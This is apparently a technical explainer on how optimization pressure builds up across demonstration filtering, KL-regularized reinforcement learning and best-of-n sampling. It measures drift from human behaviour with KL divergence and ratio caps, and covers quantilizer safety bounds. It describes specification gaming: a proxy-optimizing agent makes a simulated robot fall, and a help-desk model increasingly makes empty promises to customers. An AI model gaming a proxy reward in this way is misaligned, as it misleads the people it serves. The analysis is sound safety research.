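# How optimization adds up across data filtering, fine-tuning and inference-time selection

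## What does each stage do to the human base distribution?

An AI system that learns from human demonstrations usually goes through several rounds of optimization. Its developers discard the weaker demonstrations, train a model to imitate the rest, and then improve that model against a score. When the system answers a real request (inference), they may also have it generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest. Each step makes high-scoring behaviour more likely than it was before that step. The change from one step to the next can look small even when the final system behaves very differently from the people it first learned to imitate.

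The human base distribution, p0, is the probability of each thing the demonstrators might do in a given situation, before any filtering. A stage is a step of the pipeline that shifts probability towards higher-scoring behaviour. The first stage turns p0 into p1, the second turns p1 into p2, and so on. The behaviour can be a single action, a whole written answer or a complete run of a task.

### Why designers stay near human behaviour

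Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so a system optimizes a proxy reward that stands in for what they want, the true reward. Optimizing the proxy strongly can lead to behavior that does badly on the true reward. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives a small example with a simulated hopping robot. The true reward measured how long the robot kept going and how far it travelled, while the proxy measured its average forward lean. A reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy leaned forward and fell over.

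The case for using human behaviour as an anchor is that its ordinary results are tolerable, even in respects that nobody thought to put in the score, so a system that behaves much as people do should be tolerable too. A person steering the same robot, for example, has no reason to throw it on its face. Carey turns this premise into a condition that the part of the reward the designer leaves out, averaged over what the demonstrators do, must not fall below some fixed floor. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents a related idea, that human choices mark out the domain where the proxy still works well.

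In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trust the humans only to avoid the particular bad outcomes that worry the designer. The humans don't have to be wise, or even good at the task.

### Measuring a departure

A hypothetical help desk answers complaints in four ways. Staff send a curt refusal 50% of the time (customers rate this 0), explain the rules at length 30% of the time (rated 1), fix the problem 15% of the time (rated 2), and promise something the firm cannot deliver 5% of the time (rated 3, because customers don't yet know the promise is empty). The rating is the proxy reward. Whatever the true reward is exactly, it is lower for an empty promise than for a fix.

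Suppose that training changes the four shares to 14.6%, 23.8%, 32.3% and 29.3%. The density ratio of an outcome is the number of times more likely it is after a stage than before it. Here the curt refusal has a density ratio of about 0.29 and the empty promise one of 5.9. That 5.9 is also the ratio cap, the largest density ratio over all outcomes. (Its logarithm has a name of its own, the Rényi divergence of infinite order.)

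The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, rather than the maximum, of the logarithm of the density ratio, with each outcome weighted by its new probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. For the help desk, the KL divergence is 0.53 nats, while the logarithm of the ratio cap is 1.77 nats.

Cohen and colleagues defend KL divergence as a safety-minded choice because it rises sharply when a system often does something its base policy almost never does. Raising an outcome's probability from one in ten to one in two gives a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats, while raising it from one in a million to one in two gives about 6.2, although the change in probability is similar. But because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small when a rare outcome becomes much more likely but remains rare. Raising a probability from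 one in a million to one in a thousand gives only about 0.006 nats, too little for any practical KL limit to prevent, whereas a cap on the probability ratio would prevent it if set below 1,000. The choice between limiting KL divergence and limiting the ratio therefore matters a good deal when the feared outcomes are rare.

### Filtering and imitation

The simplest stage is a filter, which keeps some outcomes and discards the rest. If the kept outcomes had total probability q in the original distribution, each one's probability is multiplied by 1/q so that the new probabilities sum to 1, and the probability of every discarded outcome drops to zero. Every stage in the pipeline likewise multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight, and the methods differ only in how that weight varies across outcomes.

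For a filter that keeps a fraction q of the demonstrations, the ratio cap is 1/q. All the survivors share that density ratio, so the KL divergence is log(1/q). This is 0.69 nats when the filter keeps the better half, 2.3 when it keeps the top tenth and 4.6 when it keeps the top hundredth. At the help desk, a filter that keeps the top fifth by customer rating removes every curt refusal and leaves only fixes and empty promises, in a ratio of three to one. It also makes empty promises five times as common as they were before.

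The developers next need a model that behaves like the demonstrations they kept. The standard approach, according to *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to map the situations in the demonstrations to the actions the experts took. Cloning is not a stage in the sense used here, because it does not aim to raise anyone's score, but it does introduce an error in a particular direction.

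Cloning fits the model by making the recorded human actions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing a KL divergence averaged over human actions. This divergence penalizes the model for missing human behaviour but hardly at all for adding behaviour the humans never show. If the humans never take a certain action and the model takes it with probability 0.001, the divergence is 0.001 nats when averaged over human actions but infinite in the reverse direction, when averaged over the model's actions. Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome case of this kind to show that a system's divergence from the humans can be unbounded even when the system matches its imitator perfectly and the imitator fits the humans closely.

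They also argue that good training would not remove the extra probability. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor lacks the evidence to rule out actions that the demonstrator would never take, so it has to assign them some probability, which later optimization can amplify. The argument concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor. Their experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, found a milder version of the effect, in their words "not catastrophic, but it is bad".

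The divergence used in training can also be averaged over the reference's outcomes instead of the optimized system's. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) infers drivers' steering and acceleration from recorded positions, clones a policy from them, and adds its divergence from the trained policy to the training loss. The reference comes from real human driving, but the divergence is averaged over the cloned policy's actions. A trained policy that spends 1% of its time on something no human driver would do therefore adds only about 0.01 nats. The figures in the rest of this section average over the optimized system's own outcomes, so the same 1% would make the divergence infinite if the reference gave that behavior zero probability.

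### Quantilizers and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Once the designer has a model of the filtered demonstrations, they can optimize it against the proxy in a deliberately limited way. One proposal is the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the options in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

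A quantilizer reweights the base distribution the same way the data filter does. It multiplies the probability of each option in the top fraction q by 1/q and sets the rest to zero. An option that straddles the threshold gets the remaining probability, which is at most 1/q times its original probability. Because no option's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, Taylor can guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Carey's quantilizers are models cloned from the top-scoring demonstrations, so they are built by filtering. A pipeline that filters its demonstrations by score and then runs a quantilizer on the resulting model therefore applies the same operation twice.

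Carey's results are a fair example of what one such stage can achieve. He tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks using human demonstrations (901 runs for a car in a valley, 3,835 for the hopping robot and 380 for a pinball game). In all three, the unrestrained optimizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true one, and the quantilizers beat it. The strictest hopping quantilizer, at q = 0.01, also clearly improved on plain imitation, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer is trained only on samples from the base distribution and only approximates the ideal quantilizer, so the theoretical guarantee does not fully carry over. Taylor showed that the method does poorly where ordinary actions already tend to turn out very well or very badly, because the premise behind anchoring to the base distribution fails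 there.

Language-model developers mostly use a softer method, KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximize reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence from another model, the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum. Moving a little probability onto an outcome changes the objective, per unit of probability moved, by that outcome's reward r minus β times the logarithm of its density ratio, up to a constant. At the optimum, no such move can improve the objective, so this change must be the same for every outcome. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore r/β plus a constant, and the weight is proportional to exp(r/β).

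Each extra point of reward then multiplies an outcome's weight by exp(1/β). The help-desk shares in the earlier example follow from this rule with β = 1 and the human staff as the reference. Doubling β to 2 keeps the system closer to that reference. The empty promise's share rises from 5% to 14% instead of 29%, and the KL divergence falls from 0.53 nats to 0.12.

Unlike the quantilizer's weight, the exponential weight never reduces the probability of an outcome to zero if the reference gives it any probability, and β alone doesn't tell the designer the maximum density ratio. That maximum is exp(r/β) for the best-scoring outcome divided by the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, so it depends on how rare high scores are. There is also no general formula for the KL divergence in terms of β alone, so someone has to measure it. All of this holds at the optimum, which a real training run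 only approaches.

### Best-of-n

The last stage happens after training. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n outputs and submits the one with the highest proxy score. If an output outscores a share F of everything the model might produce, the other n−1 draws all score lower than it with probability F^(n-1). Any of the n draws could have produced it, so, ignoring ties, selection multiplies its probability by n·F^(n-1). An output at the very top becomes n times as likely. One in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely when n is 4, and about 1/2000 as likely when n is 16.

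The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that weight over the winners. This equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log F, which is −1/n for the best of n draws, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. That is 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same ratio cap, but its divergence is the full log n. Best-of-n's divergence is nearly one nat smaller at large n because it favours the top of the ranking without excluding the rest.

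For some years researchers quoted this formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

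The formula's error comes from repeated outputs. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n−1)δ. It is close to exact for long texts, where a model almost never writes the same thing twice, and poor for yes-or-no answers or short lists of actions. In Beirami and colleagues' examples with equally likely outputs, the true divergence levelled off once n approached the number of different outputs. At the help desk, with four possible replies, the true divergence for best-of-4 is 0.57 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Because the formula overestimates the divergence, a budget based on it errs on the side of caution.

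The table applies each method separately to the original behaviour of the help-desk staff.

| | Human staff | Filter or quantilizer, q = 0.2 | KL-regularized RL, β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal (score 0) | 50% | 0% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Long explanation (score 1) | 30% | 0% | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Fix (score 2) | 15% | 75% | 32.3% | 40.5% |
| Empty promise (score 3) | 5% | 25% | 29.3% | 18.5% |
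| Ratio cap | 1 | 5 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 0 | 1.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the smallest divergence of the three methods but produces empty promises most often. The filter has three times that divergence and produces them less often. Divergence is an average over outcomes, so it does not track the frequency of the one outcome that would worry a manager.

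### KL divergence as an amount of optimization

Even so, KL divergence has become the usual measure. In a 2022 post for OpenAI, Hilton and Gao use it to quantify how much someone has optimized for a proxy, whatever the method. Filtering shows why this is reasonable, since a filter's divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that an ordinary sample would pass. A filter with a divergence of ten nats keeps about one output in 22,000.

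Hilton and Gao use the same scale to compare methods. In the settings they had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. They also warn that "not all nats are equal". At small divergences, they found best-of-n more efficient per nat. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed the reinforcement-learning model.

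Divergence in nats is always measured from a reference distribution, which in practice is seldom the human one. A stage budget is the limit a designer sets on how far one stage may move from the distribution it started from. The total departure is the divergence of the deployed system's outputs from p0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the common practice of applying the KL penalty to the distance between the current policy and the starting point of the optimization. Researchers study how best to use a "KL budget" measured from that initial model.

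The initial model for a given training stage may already have been through several earlier stages. In Lambert's account of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the developers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on more than 100,000 heavily filtered samples from an earlier model that had itself been through reinforcement learning. They then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, filtered the resulting model's outputs into a new training set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on it, and ran another round of reinforcement learning. A penalty for moving away from the model that entered the last round would not measure any of the earlier changes.

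Fine-tuning does not always start with human demonstrations either. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, begins by fine-tuning on about a million examples, most of them written by other language models. Most published measurements of KL divergence also use a pretrained or fine-tuned language model as the reference, and no one has vetted that model in the way the anchor argument assumes.

Suppose the help desk's developers keep the top tenth of their demonstrations, clone a model from them, hold reinforcement learning to 3 nats from the clone, and deploy the result with best-of-16. They would record 2.3 nats for filtering, 3 for reinforcement learning and at most 1.8 for best-of-16. Only the first figure measures distance from the staff, since each of the others is measured from the model that stage started with.

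## Do the stages' budgets add or multiply?

The help desk's three recorded figures add up to 7.1 nats. For some kinds of stage, this sum is exactly the deployed system's total departure from the staff's behaviour. For others, the total departure is much larger than the sum, or occasionally smaller, depending on the methods, their order and how far their scores agree.

### Why ratios multiply but averages need not add

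If one stage makes an outcome three times as likely and the next makes it four times as likely, the outcome ends up twelve times as likely as at the start. The ratios multiply like this for every outcome and every pair of stages, because p2/p0 equals p2/p1 times p1/p0. The log density ratios for any single outcome therefore add.

Ratio caps follow a slightly weaker rule. No outcome can gain more than the first cap times the second, and an outcome gains that much only if it has the largest density ratio at both stages. A cap of 5 followed by a cap of 4 guarantees a cap of 20 for the pair, though the true figure may be lower. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) places KL divergence and the logarithm of the cap in one family, at order 1 and infinite order respectively. Adding the stages' limits always gives a valid limit on the total for the log cap, but not for KL.

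It fails because each KL divergence is an average over a different distribution. To see how, start from the sum of logarithms for a single outcome and average both sides over p2, the outcomes of the final system:

KL(p2‖p0) = KL(p2‖p1) + the average of log(p1/p0) under p2

The first term on the right is the second stage's own divergence. The second term is the average of the first stage's log ratios, weighted by how often the final system produces each outcome. For the first stage, the developers instead recorded the average of the same log ratios under p1. If the second stage favours the outcomes that the first had already favoured, the average is higher under p2 than under p1, and the total exceeds the sum of the two stages' divergences. If the second stage favours outcomes that the first had made less likely, the average is lower under p2, and the total is smaller than the sum. With more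 stages, the final system's outcome probabilities weight the log ratios of every earlier stage.

In the help desk example, one round of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = 1 has a divergence of 0.53 nats. Its log density ratios are −1.23 for the curt refusal, −0.23 for the long explanation, 0.77 for the fix and 1.77 for the empty promise. If the developers run a second round with the same customer ratings and the same β, using the result of the first round as the new reference policy, the shares become 1.6%, 7.1%, 26.4% and 64.9%. The second round's own divergence is only 0.34 nats, so the two divergences sum to 0.87. But most answers are now empty promises, which have the highest log ratio from the first round, so the average of the first round's log ratios has risen from 0.53 to 1.31. Adding this average to the second round's 0.34 gives a total divergence from the original policy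 of 1.65 nats, nearly twice the sum of the two rounds' divergences.

Now suppose that instead of the second round, a manager deletes the empty promises, which make up 29.3% of the answers after round one. This filter has a divergence of 0.35 nats, almost the same as the second round of training. The remaining answers are curt refusals (20.6%), explanations (33.6%) and fixes (45.7%). Averaged over these answers, the first round's log ratios drop to 0.02, so the total is 0.37 nats, less than the first round had on its own. The two pipelines have nearly identical stage divergences, but one ends more than four times as far from the staff's answers as the other, so no formula that uses only those divergences could give the right total for both.

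The identity gives an upper limit when the first stage has a known ratio cap. The total is at most the second stage's KL divergence plus the logarithm of that cap, because an average can't exceed the largest value it averages over. Without a cap, the total can be arbitrarily large even when both KL budgets are modest. The first stage can multiply a rare outcome's probability by an enormous factor, and the second can then give that outcome enough weight to dominate the average.

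### A filter followed by any other stage

All survivors of a filter that keeps a fraction q share the log density ratio log(1/q), so a later stage can shift probability among them however it likes without changing the average. The identity then reduces to

KL(p2‖p0) = KL(p2‖p1) + log(1/q)

so the divergences add exactly. It makes no difference whether the later stage is another filter, a quantilizer, reinforcement learning or best-of-n, or whether its score agrees with the filter's or contradicts it.

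When the second stage is also a filter or a quantilizer, the kept fractions multiply. Keeping the top q1 and then the top q2 of what remains leaves a fraction q1·q2 of the original, so the total budget is log(1/q1) + log(1/q2). For example, a top-tenth filter followed by a quantilizer with q = 0.5 leaves a twentieth of the original distribution, for a total of 2.30 + 0.69 ≈ 3.00 nats.

The fraction q2 has to refer to the survivors of the first filter, which is easy to get wrong when different teams set the filters. Suppose one filter checks courtesy and another checks accuracy, and each would pass half of the original demonstrations. If the two checks are unrelated, a quarter of the demonstrations pass both, and the total is 1.39 nats, twice the 0.69 of a single filter. If the same half passes both, the second filter removes nothing and the total stays at 0.69. If courteous answers are mostly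 inaccurate, so that only one in a hundred demonstrations passes both, the total is 4.6 nats. The figures add correctly in all three cases if the developers measure the second filter on the data it receives.

Two things make the result inexact in practice. First, an option that straddles a quantilizer's threshold has a smaller density ratio than the other selected options, so the log ratio is no longer constant. Second, the later stages act on a clone of the filtered data, and cloning gives some probability to behaviour outside that data. If a later stage restores human behaviour that the filter had discarded, the total is less than the sum, because the system is moving partly back towards the staff's behaviour. If it selects behaviour that the staff never show, the divergence from p0 is infinite, whatever the filter did.

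### Best-of-m followed by best-of-n

Suppose a system draws four groups of four answers, keeps the best of each group, and then keeps the best of the four winners. The best of all sixteen answers must have won its own group, so the procedure is best-of-16. In general, best-of-m followed by best-of-n on the same score is best-of-mn. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) extends this rule to M successive rounds of best-of-N, which are equivalent to a single best-of-N^M, and uses it to train a model by many small selections instead of one large one.

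The ranking also shows that the budgets multiply. If F is the probability that an ordinary draw scores no higher than a given answer, then F^m is the probability that the best of m draws scores no higher. Selecting the best of n such winners raises this to the power n, which gives F^(mn), the same as selecting the best of mn ordinary draws.

For long outputs, where the formula log n − (n−1)/n is close to exact, subtracting the two stage divergences from that of best-of-mn cancels the logarithms and leaves

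total − sum = (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n)

For m = n = 4, the total for the combined selection is 1.84 nats, while the two stages' separate budgets sum to 1.27. The excess is a product of two fractions, so it is always below 1 nat for two stages. It arises because the formula subtracts up to one nat from log n. The combined selection has only one final winner, so this subtraction applies once, but the developers make it twice when they add the stages' budgets.

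The error from adding divergences grows when a pipeline has many small rounds. One best-of-2 round has a divergence of 0.19 nats, so ten rounds sum to 1.9. But ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which has a divergence of 5.9 nats. Late in the sequence, each round adds about 0.69 nats (log 2) to the actual total, although its own divergence is still 0.19. The ratio cap avoids this error because it doubles each round, reaching exactly 1,024 after ten.

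Each stage's divergence is smaller when there are only a few possible answers, as Beirami and colleagues showed for a single round, but the total still exceeds the sum of the stages. At the help desk, two rounds of best-of-2 have divergences of 0.14 and 0.17 nats, which sum to 0.31, while the total divergence is 0.57, the same as for best-of-4.

Another common way to report a stage's effect is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the new system's output beats the old one's. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time against the model it samples from. These are odds of n to 1, and the odds multiply over successive rounds. One round of best-of-4 beats the original model 80% of the time. A second round that samples from the first beats the first 80% of the time and the original model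 94% of the time.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses soft best-of-n, a variant that picks one of the n draws at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. Its behaviour ranges from that of the original model, when every draw is equally likely to be picked, to that of ordinary best-of-n, when the highest-scoring draw is almost certain to be picked. The best-of-mn equivalence no longer holds exactly, but a stage with n draws can still raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most n, because the answer has to appear among the draws before any rule can choose it. Two such stages, with m and n draws, can therefore raise it by a factor of at most mn, even if they use different scores.

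Repeating best-of-n without end drives the probability of every answer but the best to zero. At the help desk, the limit is a system that makes only empty promises, which is log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the staff's answers. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a limit exists and compares it with a version that mixes some of the original reference back in every round. The mixing multiplies powers of three distributions (the newly selected one, the current one and the original), with exponents that sum to 1. Each round therefore shrinks the log ratio accumulated so far by a constant factor before adding the new contribution, and accumulation stops once the shrinkage cancels the gain. The stages still compound as the identity describes, but part of each round now moves the system back toward the original reference.

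### The order of the stages

The order of two stages can matter even though density ratios multiply. It would not matter if each stage applied a fixed weight to each outcome, but the weights can change with the starting distribution. A top-tenth filter keeps the best tenth of whatever it receives, and best-of-5 compares each answer with others from the same model.

Suppose the developers keep the top tenth of the staff's answers and then deploy best-of-5 on the result. The filter's log ratio is constant, so the total is the sum, 2.30 + 0.81 = 3.11 nats. If they instead apply best-of-5 first and then keep the top tenth of its outputs by the same score, each stage's divergence is the same but the total is 3.87 nats.

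Best-of-5 multiplies an answer's probability by 5F^4, which is close to 5 near the top of the ranking. The filter then keeps only answers near the top, which raises the average of log(5F^4) from 0.81 to 1.57. Adding the filter's own 2.30 gives the second figure, 3.87.

The order that uses more of the optimization budget leaves only the best 2.1% of the original staff's answers. The order that uses less can produce any answer in their best 10%, and about 69% of its outputs come from the top 2.1%. The ratio cap is 50 for both orders. That is correct for the best possible answer, but it doesn't measure how much more often the higher-budget order produces answers close to the best.

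Demonstration filters normally run first, which is the favourable position. But some developers, as in the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, filter the outputs of an already optimized model and train on those that pass. This filter comes after a stage with uneven density ratios, so the total budget is larger than the sum of the stages' budgets if the filter and the earlier training favour the same outputs.

### Repeated training on the same reward

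In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the values of 1/β add across stages at the optimum. The first stage multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight proportional to exp(r/β1), and the second, starting from the result, multiplies it by one proportional to exp(r/β2). The product of these weights is proportional to exp(r·(1/β1 + 1/β2)). Two stages with β = 1 therefore produce the same distribution as one stage with β = 0.5, and ten such stages produce the same distribution as one with β = 0.1.

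*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare two procedures. One replaces the reference policy after each iteration. The other keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to β/i in iteration i. If the earlier iterations have all converged, both have the same optimum. The falling schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the reference resets. The paper's explanation is that a recent reference keeps the model near the good region it has just found, which a falling β doesn't do. So the rule that 1/β adds describes the optimum, and two runs with the same optimum can still differ if they stop before reaching it.

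The identity also gives the gap between total and sum for this kind of stage. After the first stage, the log density ratio is r/β1 minus a constant. When the developers average it over p2 instead of p1, the constant cancels and the difference is

total − sum = (average reward under p2 − average reward under p1) / β1

where the reward is the one used in the first stage. This is true for any second stage that starts from p1. At the help desk the second round of training raises the average rating from 1.76 to 2.55, so the excess is 0.78 nats. Deleting the empty promises lowers the average rating to 1.25, and the total is 0.51 nats less than the sum.

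A second stage on the same reward raises its average further, unless there is nothing left to gain, so repeated training on one reward always makes the total divergence larger than the sum of the stages' divergences. Measuring each round separately can hide this. Three rounds at the help desk, each with β = 1, have divergences of 0.53, 0.34 and 0.12 nats. These sum to about one nat, but the final system is 2.37 nats from the staff and makes empty promises 86% of the time. The later rounds have small divergences because earlier rounds have already moved probability to the answer they favour.

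Stages often use different rewards. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains a model that handles images and text on easy, then medium, then hard examples, and resets the reference to the current model between stages. The paper derives a final policy proportional to the base policy times exp((r1 + r2 + r3)/β), where r1, r2 and r3 are the rewards of the three stages. It claims that the reset prevents "cross-stage KL accumulation", but its equation only shows that the divergence from the new reference is zero at the reset, when the model and the reference are identical. The final policy still diverges from the base model because of the summed rewards in the exponent.

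### Rewards that agree, disagree or have nothing to do with each other

When the stages use different rewards, the total depends on whether outcomes that score well on one also score well on the other. The arithmetic is simplest when the scores are normally distributed over the base model's outputs. If each score is measured in standard deviations and the first stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(a1·r1), up to normalization, the distribution of r1 shifts up by a1 and keeps the same width. The divergence k1 is then a1²/2, so a one-nat stage raises the average score by about 1.41 standard deviations.

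The second stage does the same for r2, with a shift a2 and a divergence k2 of a2²/2. If the two scores have correlation ρ, raising r2 by a2 also carries r1 up by ρ·a2. The first stage's log ratio contains r1 multiplied by a1, so its average rises by ρ·a1·a2, which equals 2ρ√(k1k2). The identity then gives

KL(p2‖p0) = k1 + k2 + 2ρ√(k1k2)

If the scores are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the divergences add. If both stages use the same score, ρ is 1 and the right-hand side is (√k1 + √k2)², so the square roots of the divergences add. Three one-nat stages that use the same score produce a total of 9 nats, compared with 3 nats if their scores are uncorrelated. With the same score, the average output after all three stages is 4.2 standard deviations above the human average, and about one human answer in 90,000 scores higher than that. After the first stage alone, about one human answer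 in 13 scores higher than the average output.

Negative correlation makes the stages partly cancel. Two one-nat stages with ρ = −0.5 end one nat from the starting distribution, and with ρ = −1 the second undoes the first. Designers are more likely to encounter weak positive correlation, because most rewards for a given product value some of the same things. Over many stages, even weak correlation raises the total substantially. Ten one-nat stages whose scores have pairwise correlations of 0.2 total 28 nats, compared with 10 if the scores are unrelated and 100 if they are identical.

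For small steps between normal distributions, the aligned case also gives close to the largest possible total divergence. In *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that two steps with small divergences ε1 and ε2 can produce a total of at most ε1 + ε2 + 2√(ε1ε2), plus negligible terms. This is the same expression as above with ρ = 1. Two equal steps can therefore produce four times the divergence of one step. An earlier proof had given an upper bound of eight times.

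For larger steps the worst case is more severe, because the stages may change the width of the distribution as well as its centre. Two one-nat steps can then total as much as 8.14 nats instead of 4. This happens when each step leaves the average unchanged and multiplies the variance by about 4.5. Ordinary reward maximization doesn't do this, but a score that rewards unusual outputs in either direction could.

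Real scores are not exactly normal, and a score with a maximum can't keep rising. The help desk has only four ratings, so its scores are far from normal. Even so, adding square roots predicts a total of 1.72 nats for its first two rounds of training, where the true total is 1.65. For three rounds it predicts 2.76, against a true total of 2.37. The rule overshoots more as the system approaches the top rating, but it is still closer than the plain sum, which gives 0.99 for three rounds.

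### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning leave different tails

Two best-of-n stages exceed the sum by less than a nat, while two reinforcement-learning stages can exceed it by any amount, even though the methods are closely related. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-n is the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning when the reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank F and β = 1/(n−1), if the model never gives the same answer twice. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for an ordinary reward and single outputs with distinct scores, the two methods coincide only if the scores have a maximum and thin out exponentially below it.

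The values of 1/β add when they are expressed in terms of the same reward. Two rounds of best-of-4 each have 1/β = 3, but the second round ranks answers against the improved model. An answer with rank F under the original model has rank F^4 under the improved one. Since log F^4 = 4 log F, the second round contributes 12 in terms of the original reward. The total is 15, which is the value of 1/β for best-of-16, the actual result of the two rounds. Training twice against the fixed reward log F with β = 1/3 would give a total of 6, equivalent to best-of-7.

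In a longer pipeline, the methods differ in how they treat the best outputs. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, however high its score, while exponential weights keep growing with the score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that, for long outputs and a suitably large n, the divergence between the two methods becomes negligible per token (a token is a word or part of a word). But a per-token average is a poor guide to the rare top-scoring outputs that a later selection stage is meant to find.

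The following total for the help desk's planned pipeline assumes that the clone copies the filtered data exactly, that the reward model's scores are normally distributed over the clone's answers, and that the developers use the same reward model for training and for best-of-16. A training stage of 3 nats raises the average score by 2.45 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 16 answers raises it by another 1.77. Selection also raises the training stage's average log ratio by the product of these two numbers, 4.3 nats. Training and selection together therefore move the system 9.2 nats from the clone, instead of the 4.8 given by adding their recorded budgets. The filter's 2.3 nats add to this without any correction, so the total is about 11.5 nats instead of 7.1.

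If the developers had replaced the training with best-of-54, which also has a divergence of 3 nats, the total would have been 8.1. The training stage makes an answer four standard deviations above the clone's average about 900 times as likely, while best-of-54 makes it at most 54 times as likely.

The table lists the composition rules, where k1 and k2 are the divergences of the two stages. The reinforcement learning entries assume that training reaches its optimum.

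| Stages, in order | What adds | What multiplies | Total KL against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two stages | Each outcome's log density ratios | Each outcome's density ratios; ratio caps at worst | Above, equal or below |
| Filter, then any stage on the survivors | KL divergences | Kept fractions, if the second stage is also a filter | Equal |
| Best-of-m, then best-of-n, same score | log m and log n | Numbers of draws | Above by (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n), always under 1 nat |
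| Best-of-n, then a top-q filter, same score | log n and log(1/q), the log caps | Ratio caps, n and 1/q | Above by less than 1 nat |
| KL-regularized RL twice, same reward | Values of 1/β; also √KL if scores are normal | Exponential weights | Above; by 2√(k1k2) if scores are normal |
| KL-regularized RL on two rewards with correlation ρ | Rewards, each divided by its β | Exponential weights | Differs by 2ρ√(k1k2) if scores are normal |

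## What safety guarantee survives several stages?

The help desk's planned pipeline would leave the system about 11.5 nats from its staff. A manager can't tell from that figure how often the system might do something the staff almost never do, such as giving one customer another customer's account details. A ratio cap limits that frequency directly, and caps carry over from one stage to the next. A limit on KL divergence rules out much less, particularly when the harm is rare.

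### The quantilizer guarantee

Let the cost of an outcome be the harm it does, on a scale where harmless outcomes cost zero and nothing costs less than zero. The designer doesn't need to know these costs. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q gives each outcome at most 1/q times its base probability. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by the outcome's cost keeps it true, because the cost is never negative. Summing over all outcomes then gives Taylor's guarantee:

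expected cost under p1 ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under p0

In MIRI's illustration, an agent that picks at random from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as one that samples from the base distribution, and an agent that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. The ratio cap is the only property of the quantilizer that the proof uses, so the guarantee holds however badly the designer chose the score, and best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

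To keep expected cost within 1/q times the base level for every possible cost, a designer needs a ratio cap, which limits each outcome's probability to 1/q times its base probability. If only one outcome is harmful, the expected cost is proportional to that outcome's probability, so the probability needs the same limit as the cost. Any outcome might be the harmful one, so the limit has to apply to all of them. A quantilizer gets the highest score under this limit by raising the probabilities of the best outcomes as far as the cap allows until no probability is left to assign. MIRI calls quantilization optimal in this sense.

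The guarantee weakens if the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Carey supposes that the left-out part of the reward averages at least −k among the demonstrators and never exceeds some maximum b. Under a quantilizer, that part then averages at least −k/q − b(1/q − 1). With k = 1 and q = 0.1, this lower bound is −10 if b is zero and −55 if b is 5. If the left-out part has no maximum, there is no guarantee. Large left-out benefits may have offset large left-out harms among the demonstrators, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and discard the benefits.

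The theory applied to only one of Carey's three tasks, pinball, because only pinball had an upper limit on the left-out reward. The pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, which is consistent with the guarantee. It limits how much harm a quantilizer can add but doesn't promise an improvement.

### Caps over several stages

Because ratio caps multiply at worst, the same proof works for a whole pipeline. If the stages have caps C1, C2 and so on up to Ck, then

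expected cost under pk ≤ C1 × C2 × … × Ck × expected cost under p0

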